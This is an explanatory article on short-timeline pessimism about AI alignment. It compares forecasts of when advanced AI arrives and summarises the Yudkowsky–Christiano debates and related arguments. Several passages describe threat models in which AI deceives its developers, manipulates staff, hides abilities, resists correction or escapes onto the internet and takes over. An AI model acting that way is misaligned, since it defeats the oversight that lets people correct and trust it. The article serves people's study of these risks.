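# Short-timeline pessimism about AI alignment and how it differs from long-horizon risk estimates

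## What is being predicted, and by when

Short-timeline pessimism about AI alignment is the view that companies will build AI systems able to overpower humanity within a few years, that nobody will know by then how to make such systems do what people intend, and that catastrophe will probably follow. Most people who hold this view work in or around AI safety, a small research field that studies the harm very capable AI could do. Others in the field instead give a long-horizon estimate, which is the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in the coming decades or before 2100. The public tends to hear both judgements as a percentage alone, and the percentages can be identical.

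Suppose two researchers, Ann and Ben, each put the risk of disaster from AI at 50%, but Ann means within ten years and Ben means within a hundred. If Ben spreads his risk evenly over the century, he puts only 5% on the coming decade, so Ann thinks disaster in that decade is ten times as likely as he does. They will disagree about most practical questions. Ann has little reason to found an academic field that needs fifteen years to produce results and a strong reason to campaign for an emergency halt to AI development, while Ben may think the field is an excellent idea and the halt premature. Ann will want to study today's AI systems because she expects the dangerous one to resemble them, but Ben has to allow for machines built on principles that nobody has thought of yet.

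### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, such as a system that could take over if it turned against its makers. A system that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at everything else might be transformative without being an AGI, and an AGI that cost more than the staff it replaced might change little at first.

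Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. People debating catastrophe use a lower standard and count a system as aligned if it does not kill or disempower everyone.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI or transformative AI arrives. People usually give only the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People often quote a p(doom) without a horizon, the year by which the catastrophe would have happened, such as 2030, 2070 or 2100.

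Even careful speakers shift between different events when they discuss AI timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that a "timeline" may refer to, including the arrival of a system with some stated capability, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and the death of everyone. These events could be years apart. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "lose control" as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

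### Three judgements in one number

The probability someone gives for an AI catastrophe by a given date depends on when they expect AGI to arrive, how hard they think alignment is, and what they expect companies and governments to do in the meantime. People can reach the same probability from very different judgements. If any delay between AGI and catastrophe is ignored, someone who gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035 and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it arrives would put the chance of catastrophe by 2035 at 30%. Someone who gives only a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, but is certain it would cause a catastrophe, would also reach 30%. If news of faster AI progress led both to raise their probability of AGI by 2035 to 90%, the first person's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 45% and the second's to 90%.

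The best-known pessimists based their view on the difficulty of alignment rather than on a predicted date for AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In late 2021 they argued in chatrooms with researchers from other groups. Yudkowsky's outlook was already "incredibly grim", as MIRI put it in its index of the conversations, because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment and he had no promising idea for changing that. But he also said in those conversations that nobody knew how to build AGI and that it was hard to tell how far off it was.

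His main opponent was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training on human feedback that the company later used for ChatGPT. Christiano expected the technology of the day to scale up steadily over the coming decades, with gradual and predictable effects. So the two men disagreed about how AGI would arrive as well as how dangerous it would be.

MIRI posted the transcripts on the two sites where much of the dispute has taken place: LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded, and the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement trying to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists a companion piece, Soares's comments on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, a horizon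 of half a century that was normal at the time.

Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, speaking for himself, he gave several estimates that a careless reader could mistake for conflicting answers to the same question.

- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the figure in that headline. It is a probability of catastrophe with a horizon of about a year.
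- As Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised an interview with him, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, if nobody slows down. That is a judgement about arrival.
- In the same interview he said that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, which is a judgement about difficulty.
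- Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This figure has a condition and no date.

The estimates of 10%, one in three and 50% are compatible. Christiano's 50% is conditional, so quoting it without the condition misreports him, while quoting only the 10% makes him sound much less worried than he is.

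### How "short" came to mean a few years

The meaning of "short timelines" has changed so much that older texts mislead. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, an April 2025 essay on her site *Rising Tide*. Before ChatGPT, she wrote, people with short timelines claimed there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years, and people with long timelines answered that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next 30 or so. She recalls a 2016 blog post that used 8,500 words to defend a probability of just over 10% that such AI would arrive by 2036. Toner prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways that it confuses more than it clarifies, while the vaguer phrase at least prompts listeners to ask "human-level at what?"

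The practical conclusions have changed along with the predicted dates. In the older debate, short timelines were a reason to begin work that might take decades, such as safety research, international agreement on which systems were too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading companies. By early 2026, "short" commonly meant two to five years, which is too little time for most of that work. Many defenders of "long" timelines by then expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, roughly what defenders of short timelines used to predict.

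The shift to shorter timelines extended beyond the people Toner knew in tech circles. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Toner's essay had objected that it was limited to them, which is a fair qualification of the essay's claim. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compared five types of expert and found that every group had brought its estimates forward in recent years. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over roughly five years. 80,000 Hours also judged none of the forecasts especially reliable, so the fact that they all moved earlier is weaker evidence than it looks.

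By November 2026, some people had shortened their forecasts from years to months. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that "monumentally transformative things" might well happen "within months rather than years". But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even among people who fear AI takeover was still that the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

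### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Several new forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive appeared in October and November 2026. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved all their forecasts forward. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, who expects slower change. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reported the view of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a panel survey, some months older, of AI experts and superforecasters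 (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
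| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, on the definition below | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
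| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, so that progress speeds itself up.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It first asked its expert panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked the experts to assume that this happens and forecast the year. Their answers put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier.

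Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the panel's view. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly.

The AI Futures Project attaches a different condition to its forecasts. In August 2026, when it published the previous round, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), it decided that its forecasts would from then on describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, leaving out the chance that governments or companies hold development back. An arrival in 2029 after a two-year pause would therefore not count against a forecast of 2027.

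The definitions probably explain little of the two-decade gap between the project and the panel. Top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill, since it has to beat the best people and not just the 90th percentile, yet the project's forecast for it is far earlier. The panel's requirements of commercial release, limited cost and majority agreement must add some delay, but hardly twenty years. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will speed up its own development, and from the panel having answered before the autumn's news.

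That news was a 5 November report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model forecast three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

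They then extrapolated in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, put the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks at each level of automation pointed to late 2027. The project's full model, using only the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Lifland's median before the report had been around 2030.

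This large revision rests mainly on one document, which outsiders cannot properly check. Mother Jones reported that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and that the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the firm's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

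The panel's later dates are also open to doubt. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The panel's own answers show the same pattern. In the spring, its experts were asked to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, and METR had already credited a model with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

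Such tests may overstate what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work. He found that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could manage at 80% reliability inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is good evidence against reading benchmark scores as a measure of ordinary work, but it does not refute METR's estimate, which concerns the pace of progress at Anthropic. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed.

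## The argument that alignment research will run out of time

In early September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from a group of invited, mostly anonymous people in a chatroom. The transcript came out two months later as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He covered the same topics in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which MIRI now hosts with a newer introduction.

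Yudkowsky told the chatroom that he did not have very long timelines, and the transcript opens with Soares's 85% for AGI by 2070, but the argument rests on how two speeds compare. Take whatever the field learns about alignment over the next N years at its present pace, he said, and set it against the AGI that arrives after N years. The result is that everybody dies very quickly. His premises are roughly these:

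1. Chips and know-how spread, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI.
2. Once one developer can build an AGI able to kill everyone, others will be able to do so within three months to two years.
3. Making such an AGI safe to run at full power takes longer than that, even for a developer who wants to.
4. Nobody can correct a mistake made the first time such a system runs.
5. An AI weak enough to be safe cannot stop the other developers.

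If all five hold, someone eventually runs an unaligned AGI and everyone dies. Yudkowsky adds that AI researchers make this happen sooner whenever they publish.

### A deadline that no single company controls

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, he wrote, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

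In the September chatroom, he described a scenario in which DeepMind builds AGI first. Unless a government immediately steals the code, another company has AGI a year later. If that company is Anthropic, it might also refrain from pushing its system to dangerous levels. Two years on, Facebook's research lab, hobbyists and various intelligence agencies start to acquire AGI, and he could not see how the world would survive past that point. He had in mind a system that could be made more capable just by adding computing power, so a thief could make it lethal without any new ideas.

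A participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky answered that many developers would be eager to build one because they think it would be impressive or profitable and do not expect it to destroy anything. His argument therefore holds even if no developer intends harm, as long as one is less worried than the rest.

Another participant said this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry, and that Earth was never going to do that. He said the problem was technical relative to any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible. So when he blames technical difficulty, he assumes weak cooperation between countries. Someone who expects more cooperation from governments could accept everything he says about alignment and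 still reject his deadline.

His figures for the competitor lag are guesses that range from three months to three years across the two texts, and he offers no measurements for any of them. The exact figure within that range matters fairly little to him, though a lag of twenty years would be different. He said alignment would take a miracle even if the leading developer prevented all leaks and had two full years to work.

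Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that AI researchers use up. Keeping a result private uses the least. Announcing it uses more, and releasing a paper on the method, then the code, then the trained model uses more at each step. Each step also brings more prestige, so researchers have an incentive to release everything. Because he did not expect them to act against their incentives, he asked DeepMind and other labs to let researchers earn promotion for discoveries they never publish.

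Secrecy would also have to start early. If a company waits until its system is obviously about to become AGI, its competitors will already have almost everything they need, and the next one will catch up in about three months. He didn't trust ordinary confidentiality either, because he thought that if 150 people at a company know an idea, some of them will end up talking about it casually with outsiders.

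### Why aligning a weak system does not help

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that building only AI too weak to do harm would not stop another lab, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that whoever has AGI first must use it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to keep everyone else from building an unaligned one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He does not recommend doing this, but uses it to give a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

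One participant in the September chatroom wanted to buy time by confining AI to well-specified tasks in which people understand and approve each action. Yudkowsky agreed that AI could do many things that way, such as generating pictures of cats, but thought none of them would save the world. He thought an AI that designed nanotechnology, meaning machines built up from molecules, would be powerful enough to do so. But no human can read a long DNA sequence and reliably predict what will happen if a laboratory makes the proteins it codes for, so human approval would be an effective safeguard only for outputs too simple to save the world.

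A weak AI could prevent disaster only if there were a task that a harmless system could do, that would stop every other AGI project, and that people cannot already do without AI. Yudkowsky says that nobody has named such a task because none exists. He relies partly on the failure to find an example, which is weak evidence when few people have looked. But the requirements are hard to meet together, because if modest help from a harmless AI were enough to shut down every rival project, people would probably be close to managing it already.

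### The first critical try

Suppose the leading developer accepts all this and builds something strong enough. Yudkowsky counts a system as dangerous if, for instance, it could design nanotechnology and pay somebody to combine the ingredients, or get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. The first time anyone operates such a system is the first critical try. Developers can experiment on weaker systems as much as they like beforehand, but if this one is misaligned, nobody will be left to fix it.

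Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to produce more of what scored well. They cannot do this with a system able to kill or deceive the people doing the scoring, because the first really bad output would leave them unable to continue. They therefore have to instil good behaviour in a weaker system and hope that it lasts as the system grows stronger.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's competence to carry over to new situations but its trained restraint to fail, and he illustrates this with arithmetic. If trainers taught a young AGI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain special contexts and then scaled it up without further training, he would expect the stronger system to work out that the answer is 4, because whatever makes it good at arithmetic in general applies more widely than one local exception. Similarly, if trainers penalised a weak AI whenever they caught it manipulating people,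 he would expect a much stronger version, searching for ways to achieve its goals, to rediscover manipulation in forms that people cannot recognise.

He also expects many problems to appear late. *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is to fool its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will show up only after AIs have begun to deceive. Other problems cannot arise sooner even in principle, such as how an AI behaves once it sees that it really could kill its operators and take over. Developers could try to provoke these problems early in the laboratory, but to be safe they would have to foresee every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still works on the real problem.

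### Possible in principle, but not in time

Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky compares the situation to the development of neural networks, the technology behind current AI. Each artificial neuron applies a small formula to its input. For the first decades most researchers used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers very hard to train. The ReLU, or max(x, 0), is much simpler and works far better. It passes on the input if that is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Anybody could have written it down at the start, yet the field took decades to discover, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky fears that people will go into the first critical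 try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept an AGI that did something pivotal with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Ngo, an alignment researcher who debated him in late 2021, later remarked that whenever Ngo said "oh so you think X is impossible", Yudkowsky would answer that all these things were possible, just really, really hard. Yudkowsky added that they were hard to do correctly on the first try, when a failed attempt kills you.

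Some promising methods may fail only because they need more time than there is. In the September chatroom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that nobody should deploy an AI without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked whether Omohundro was picturing an AGI built 70 years from now on entirely different principles. Today's systems are enormous arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, and Yudkowsky did not see how a theorem about those numbers could show that the AI was not trying to harm anyone. Omohundro thought such systems were a temporary stage and hoped the field would leave them behind fairly soon. The usefulness of his proposal depends largely on whether the field does so before AGI arrives.

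### A simple model

The argument combines a claim about time with a claim about difficulty, and a small model helps to keep them apart. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let T be the years until somebody builds AGI, and D the years of delay that people manage to add, including any time the leader can safely wait before a competitor catches up. Let R be the years of research that alignment needs, and q the chance that the finished result works on the first critical try. Then

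P(success) = P(R ≤ T + D) × q

Suppose R is 5 years with probability 0.2, 15 years with probability 0.3 and 40 years with probability 0.5. Two people accept these figures, but one puts the probability q that a finished solution would work at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.1.

| Years available (T + D) | Chance that the research is finished | Success if q = 0.9 | Success if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
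| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 50 | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Two people can both say that alignment has no chance of success with four years to go, yet disagree about what would happen with 50. The first would become optimistic, because their pessimism is about the deadline. The second would still expect to die. Extra decades of the same kind of research would do little to reassure them without a better way of making AI safe, or some way to survive a failed attempt.

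The two people will also value a short delay differently. Yudkowsky asked chatroom participants what a delay of three months or two years would be for "if we all die at the end". In the example, adding three months to the four years does not change either person's chance of success. Adding two years brings the total past five, which raises the chance to 18% for the person with q = 0.9 and to 2% for the other. If the values of R were spread more smoothly, every extra month would help a little, but the ratio between their chances would stay at nine to one.

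The model simplifies in several ways. Researchers who found a solution years early would keep testing it, so q should rise with the time remaining. A partial solution may also be better than none. R and T are not independent, because some discoveries help people both build AGI and align it.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both factors. When a participant told him that he undervalued small research problems, he replied that the participant probably had longer timelines and a lower estimate of the total difficulty, and that he did not dispute what small problems could add up to over decades. In *AGI Ruin* he notes that meeting a deadline would be a terrifying challenge even with unlimited retries, as would succeeding on a single try even with unlimited time. He thinks people would succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he does not say that a century would be enough with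 only one try.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that hiring more alignment researchers largely cannot make up for a lack of time. In his hypothetical example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Researchers can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

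If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the long pieces. If somebody then brings AGI forward by two years, those pieces will not be ready, even if that person's work also completes all 900 person-years of the other research at once. In the notation above, hiring more people cannot reduce R below 25. Soares uses the example to criticize researchers who make AI more capable and defend this by saying that their work helps alignment even more. He thinks their work uses up scarce years and contributes a kind of labour that isn't scarce.

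He expects long sequences because alignment seems to him to need new concepts, and he thinks these come slowly. He doubts that anyone could develop something like general relativity without withdrawing for years to rethink the basics. He says that fields often start from slightly wrong ideas, and that it takes a new generation, trained in those ideas but not yet attached to them, to see past them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, no matter how important the field has become. By contrast, many people can easily divide up the work of observing present-day AI systems.

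A commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be the most sequential work people do, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when a country assigns many people to it in wartime. A reply granted that engineers could work on alignment in parallel once somebody knew what to build, but said that the field had no idea what a solution would involve even in principle. Another commenter accepted Soares's case only if success requires a complete theory of alignment. This commenter suggested that practical methods that work on the systems of the day might be enough to align AI at about human level, and that people could then use those systems to help align the next ones.

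The force of Soares's argument depends on whether alignment resembles general relativity or bridge-building, and his invented numbers cannot settle that. In the comments, a reader asked whether he had a similar model for building an unaligned AGI, and guessed that he saw little sequential work left there. If that is right, a large influx of money and talent into AI would bring AGI nearer without speeding up the slowest part of alignment research.

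### How much weaker systems can teach

Christiano replied to *AGI Ruin* within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts much of it. He thinks that AI systems could well disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, that there may be no agreed warning beforehand, and that no current plan for alignment has a particularly high chance of working without a lot of trial and revision. But the first disagreement on his list is central to the argument. He says Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which he rejects.

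Christiano points out that researchers can already tell whether they are making progress, using toy models of alignment failures, unmet standards for understanding the inside of an AI, and unanswered theoretical questions. But he argues that nothing forces them to finish, because a company can build valuable products without solving alignment. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. One commenter doubted that companies could build such products without solving alignment, arguing that nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things.

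The same ambiguity came up in November 2021 in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, said it was clearly true that people die if they build a superintelligence they can neither control nor align. He mostly did not believe that work on controllable systems would teach people almost nothing about that situation, but he could think of three reasons someone might believe it. Weak systems may respond well to alignment methods only because they lack whatever makes intelligence general. Weak systems may also be misaligned already and behave well in order to survive until they can act. Or progress may be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems before the first dangerous one arrives.

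Yudkowsky answered that researchers do learn something from early failures. The 1950s Dartmouth researchers hoped to produce strong AI over a summer, and they learned from their failure that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI in 1957. This is true, but AI researchers kept failing for decades and eventually found methods that work. The Dartmouth example shows that learning from failure is slow, so it supports the deadline more than the claim that researchers can learn little from weaker systems.

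He gave a better reply in the same conversation. He imagined DeepMind training a system that one day starts trying to manipulate the staff. In his scenario, the company's leaders understand what this means and know that training the behaviour away would only hide it. But they have no way to remove the cause, and as AGI gets easier for everyone else to build, they can only wait for somebody else to destroy the world. A warning sign gives researchers something to study but not a solution, and their competitors won't slow down unless they heed it too.

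Christiano also responds to the argument that deception will keep other alignment problems hidden. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, that failure will kill them, and the later problems won't matter. If they succeed, they can study the later problems. This answers the worry that half the list is invisible, but it means researchers have to work on the problems in sequence, and they may not reach the later ones if they solve deception with only a few months left.

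### Gradual progress

The value of weaker systems also depends on how closely the last safe one resembles the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky expects a drastic shift as AI passes from low to high intelligence, with several safeguards failing at about the same time. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave as many descendants as possible, but late in the species' history they rapidly acquired technology, including contraception, and stopped doing what they had been selected for.

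Christiano sees no reason to expect such a leap from the foreseeable ways of building AI. He expects developers to keep training their systems as they become more capable, so each level will be only slightly beyond the last one they examined. AI will gradually get better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do. He also doesn't expect AIs to conceal their abilities for long, because developers constantly select for impressive results, and a system that held back would lose out to one that did not. By the time some AI can design nanotechnology, people will have seen another do something slightly less impressive. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding to the one with evolution. If people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks, the results would quite likely have been friendly and correctable across the present range of human ability.

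If Christiano is right, the first critical try would be one more step in a long series of similar ones, and q would be much higher than Yudkowsky thinks. But gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano expects AI to go from having large effects on the world to changing it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. If twenty small steps happened in a year, researchers would have an average of less than three weeks to learn from each.

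Yudkowsky had already partly conceded this point in the September chat. He had been surprised by how little complexity a system needed to become general, and by how fast such systems improved with more computing power. This made it more plausible to him that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he was not sure that this helped. A later comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes an intermediate view. Progress could be gradual and predictable and still end in a jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it, because it may be hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. Any plan to use such systems for defence requires being able to stop at that level.

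### Whether one decisive act is necessary

Premise 5 assumes that the first aligned AI must stop all the others at once. Christiano calls this idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and taking up the resources that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. He also thinks the idea is politically toxic, because a company strong enough to impose a worldwide restriction on computers could impose anything else it liked, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He concedes that success for a traditional campaign for such a restriction would be historically unusual, but it still seems to him much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival imply.

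If many aligned systems are at work by the end of the competitor lag, when a careless developer builds an unaligned one, the world will have some defences, which the original argument assumes it lacks. How well those systems would protect people is uncertain, since destroying things is often easier than defending them, and Christiano states most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

Ngo raised a related possibility in his own debate with Yudkowsky, which Shah summarised and Ngo then corrected. He does not believe that every AGI could destroy the world, since humans have general intelligence and cannot. Systems that are less general, or less inclined to act on their own, might therefore still be capable enough to help save it. Developers might build an AI that only states plans for people to carry out, or one whose main aim is to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference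 to its user. Ngo was also more hopeful that people would agree not to use the riskiest systems.

Yudkowsky compared asking for weak systems that do world-saving work to asking for water that is not wet. He thinks the danger comes from how powerful the work is, whatever kind of system does it. People gain little safety by carrying out an AI's plan themselves if the plan is powerful enough to save the world and they cannot understand it.

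Shah agreed that powerful planning is the frightening part, but argued that measures like Ngo's raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned system becomes lethal, even though they do not solve alignment. A plan that people must carry out themselves can kill everyone only if it is too complicated for them to see where it leads. Shah thought there was a non-trivial chance that such measures would work until AI is strong enough for a pivotal act.

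Christiano supports that hope by arguing that in almost every field, research is much easier to check than to produce, so people could verify work they could not have done themselves. Yudkowsky's DNA example is a strong counterexample for one kind of output, but alignment researchers mostly need arguments, experiments and code, which look easier to check. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence could fool or manipulate anyone who read its arguments, so people would need grounds to trust it before reading them. This worry is serious for a superintelligence but much weaker for a system only a little better than its users.

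### How sure anyone can be

Shah told Yudkowsky that he usually agreed with each part of the argument. He thought people would have to solve the problem in question to guarantee safety, but he disagreed that they would almost certainly die without a solution. To illustrate the disagreement, he offered a reading that he called uncharitable and did not think was true, in which Yudkowsky and Soares assume the worst will happen unless there is an ironclad argument for safety.

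Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether developers could train an AI on human judgements in a range of safe situations and have it behave well in dangerous ones. Shah saw no particular reason for this to succeed, but no overwhelming reason for it to fail. Yudkowsky was confident that it would fail, because he thinks that corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct the system or switch it off, goes against the natural tendencies of any mind that is good at pursuing goals. Part of his evidence was that MIRI had tried and failed to write down a coherent formula for a corrigible mind of this kind.

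Christiano gives that failure little weight. He says that society has put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably be unable to solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. He thinks that when Yudkowsky sees a method does not work immediately, he concludes too readily that research on it will not help. Future researchers will choose the details of a method, so anyone who calls it hopeless has to show that no version of it could work. Christiano thinks people mostly do not know how hard alignment is, that it may be very hard, and that they may fail even if it is easy.

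Yudkowsky answered doubts of this kind by comparing alignment to rocketry. He said that every rocket will explode unless its builders constrain every part of it, and that the first few usually explode anyway, though people imagine that an explosion takes an unusual mistake. Engineers who misjudge a rocket, he argued, do not find that it holds up better than they expected. In most fields, newcomers start out hopeful and become cautious after they fail, but he does not expect alignment researchers to survive the failure that would teach them. The comparison is a good reason not to count on pleasant surprises, but it is no reason to put the chance of success at 1% rather than 20%. The two men also disagree about how closely training an AI resembles launching a rocket.

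The model can include Christiano's point that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose someone thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, which averages 0.5. The chance of success is then 25% with 20 years available and 50% with 50 years, both far higher than a convinced pessimist would estimate. With four years it is still zero, because no solution would be ready in time, however likely it was to work. Only uncertainty about R could raise that estimate. If there were a 10% chance that the necessary research takes three years or less, the chance of success with four years left would be 5%.

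## Whether AI systems could do the research before the deadline

People who make the deadline argument measure alignment research in years of human work. The strongest reply is that AI systems may soon do most of that work, fast enough to fit many years of it into one calendar year. If a developer is a year ahead of its competitors and its AI systems do alignment research thirty times as fast as its staff could, it has time to do the equivalent of thirty years of research before anyone catches up.

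Automated alignment research would also partly address Soares's point that hiring more people does not speed up a long series of ideas in which each builds on the last. AI systems that think ten times as fast as human researchers would get through the series sooner, except where they have to wait for experiments.

For AI systems to do the alignment research in time, at least one has to be good enough at research to help while it is still too weak, or too well aligned, to do serious harm. People have to be able to tell whether its results are correct. Companies have to use such systems enough for safety research, even though the same systems can also make AI more capable. And the research has to be finished before much stronger systems arrive.

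### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI made this idea a company programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable successors. Other AI systems would help people judge the automated researcher's work, and the team would deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

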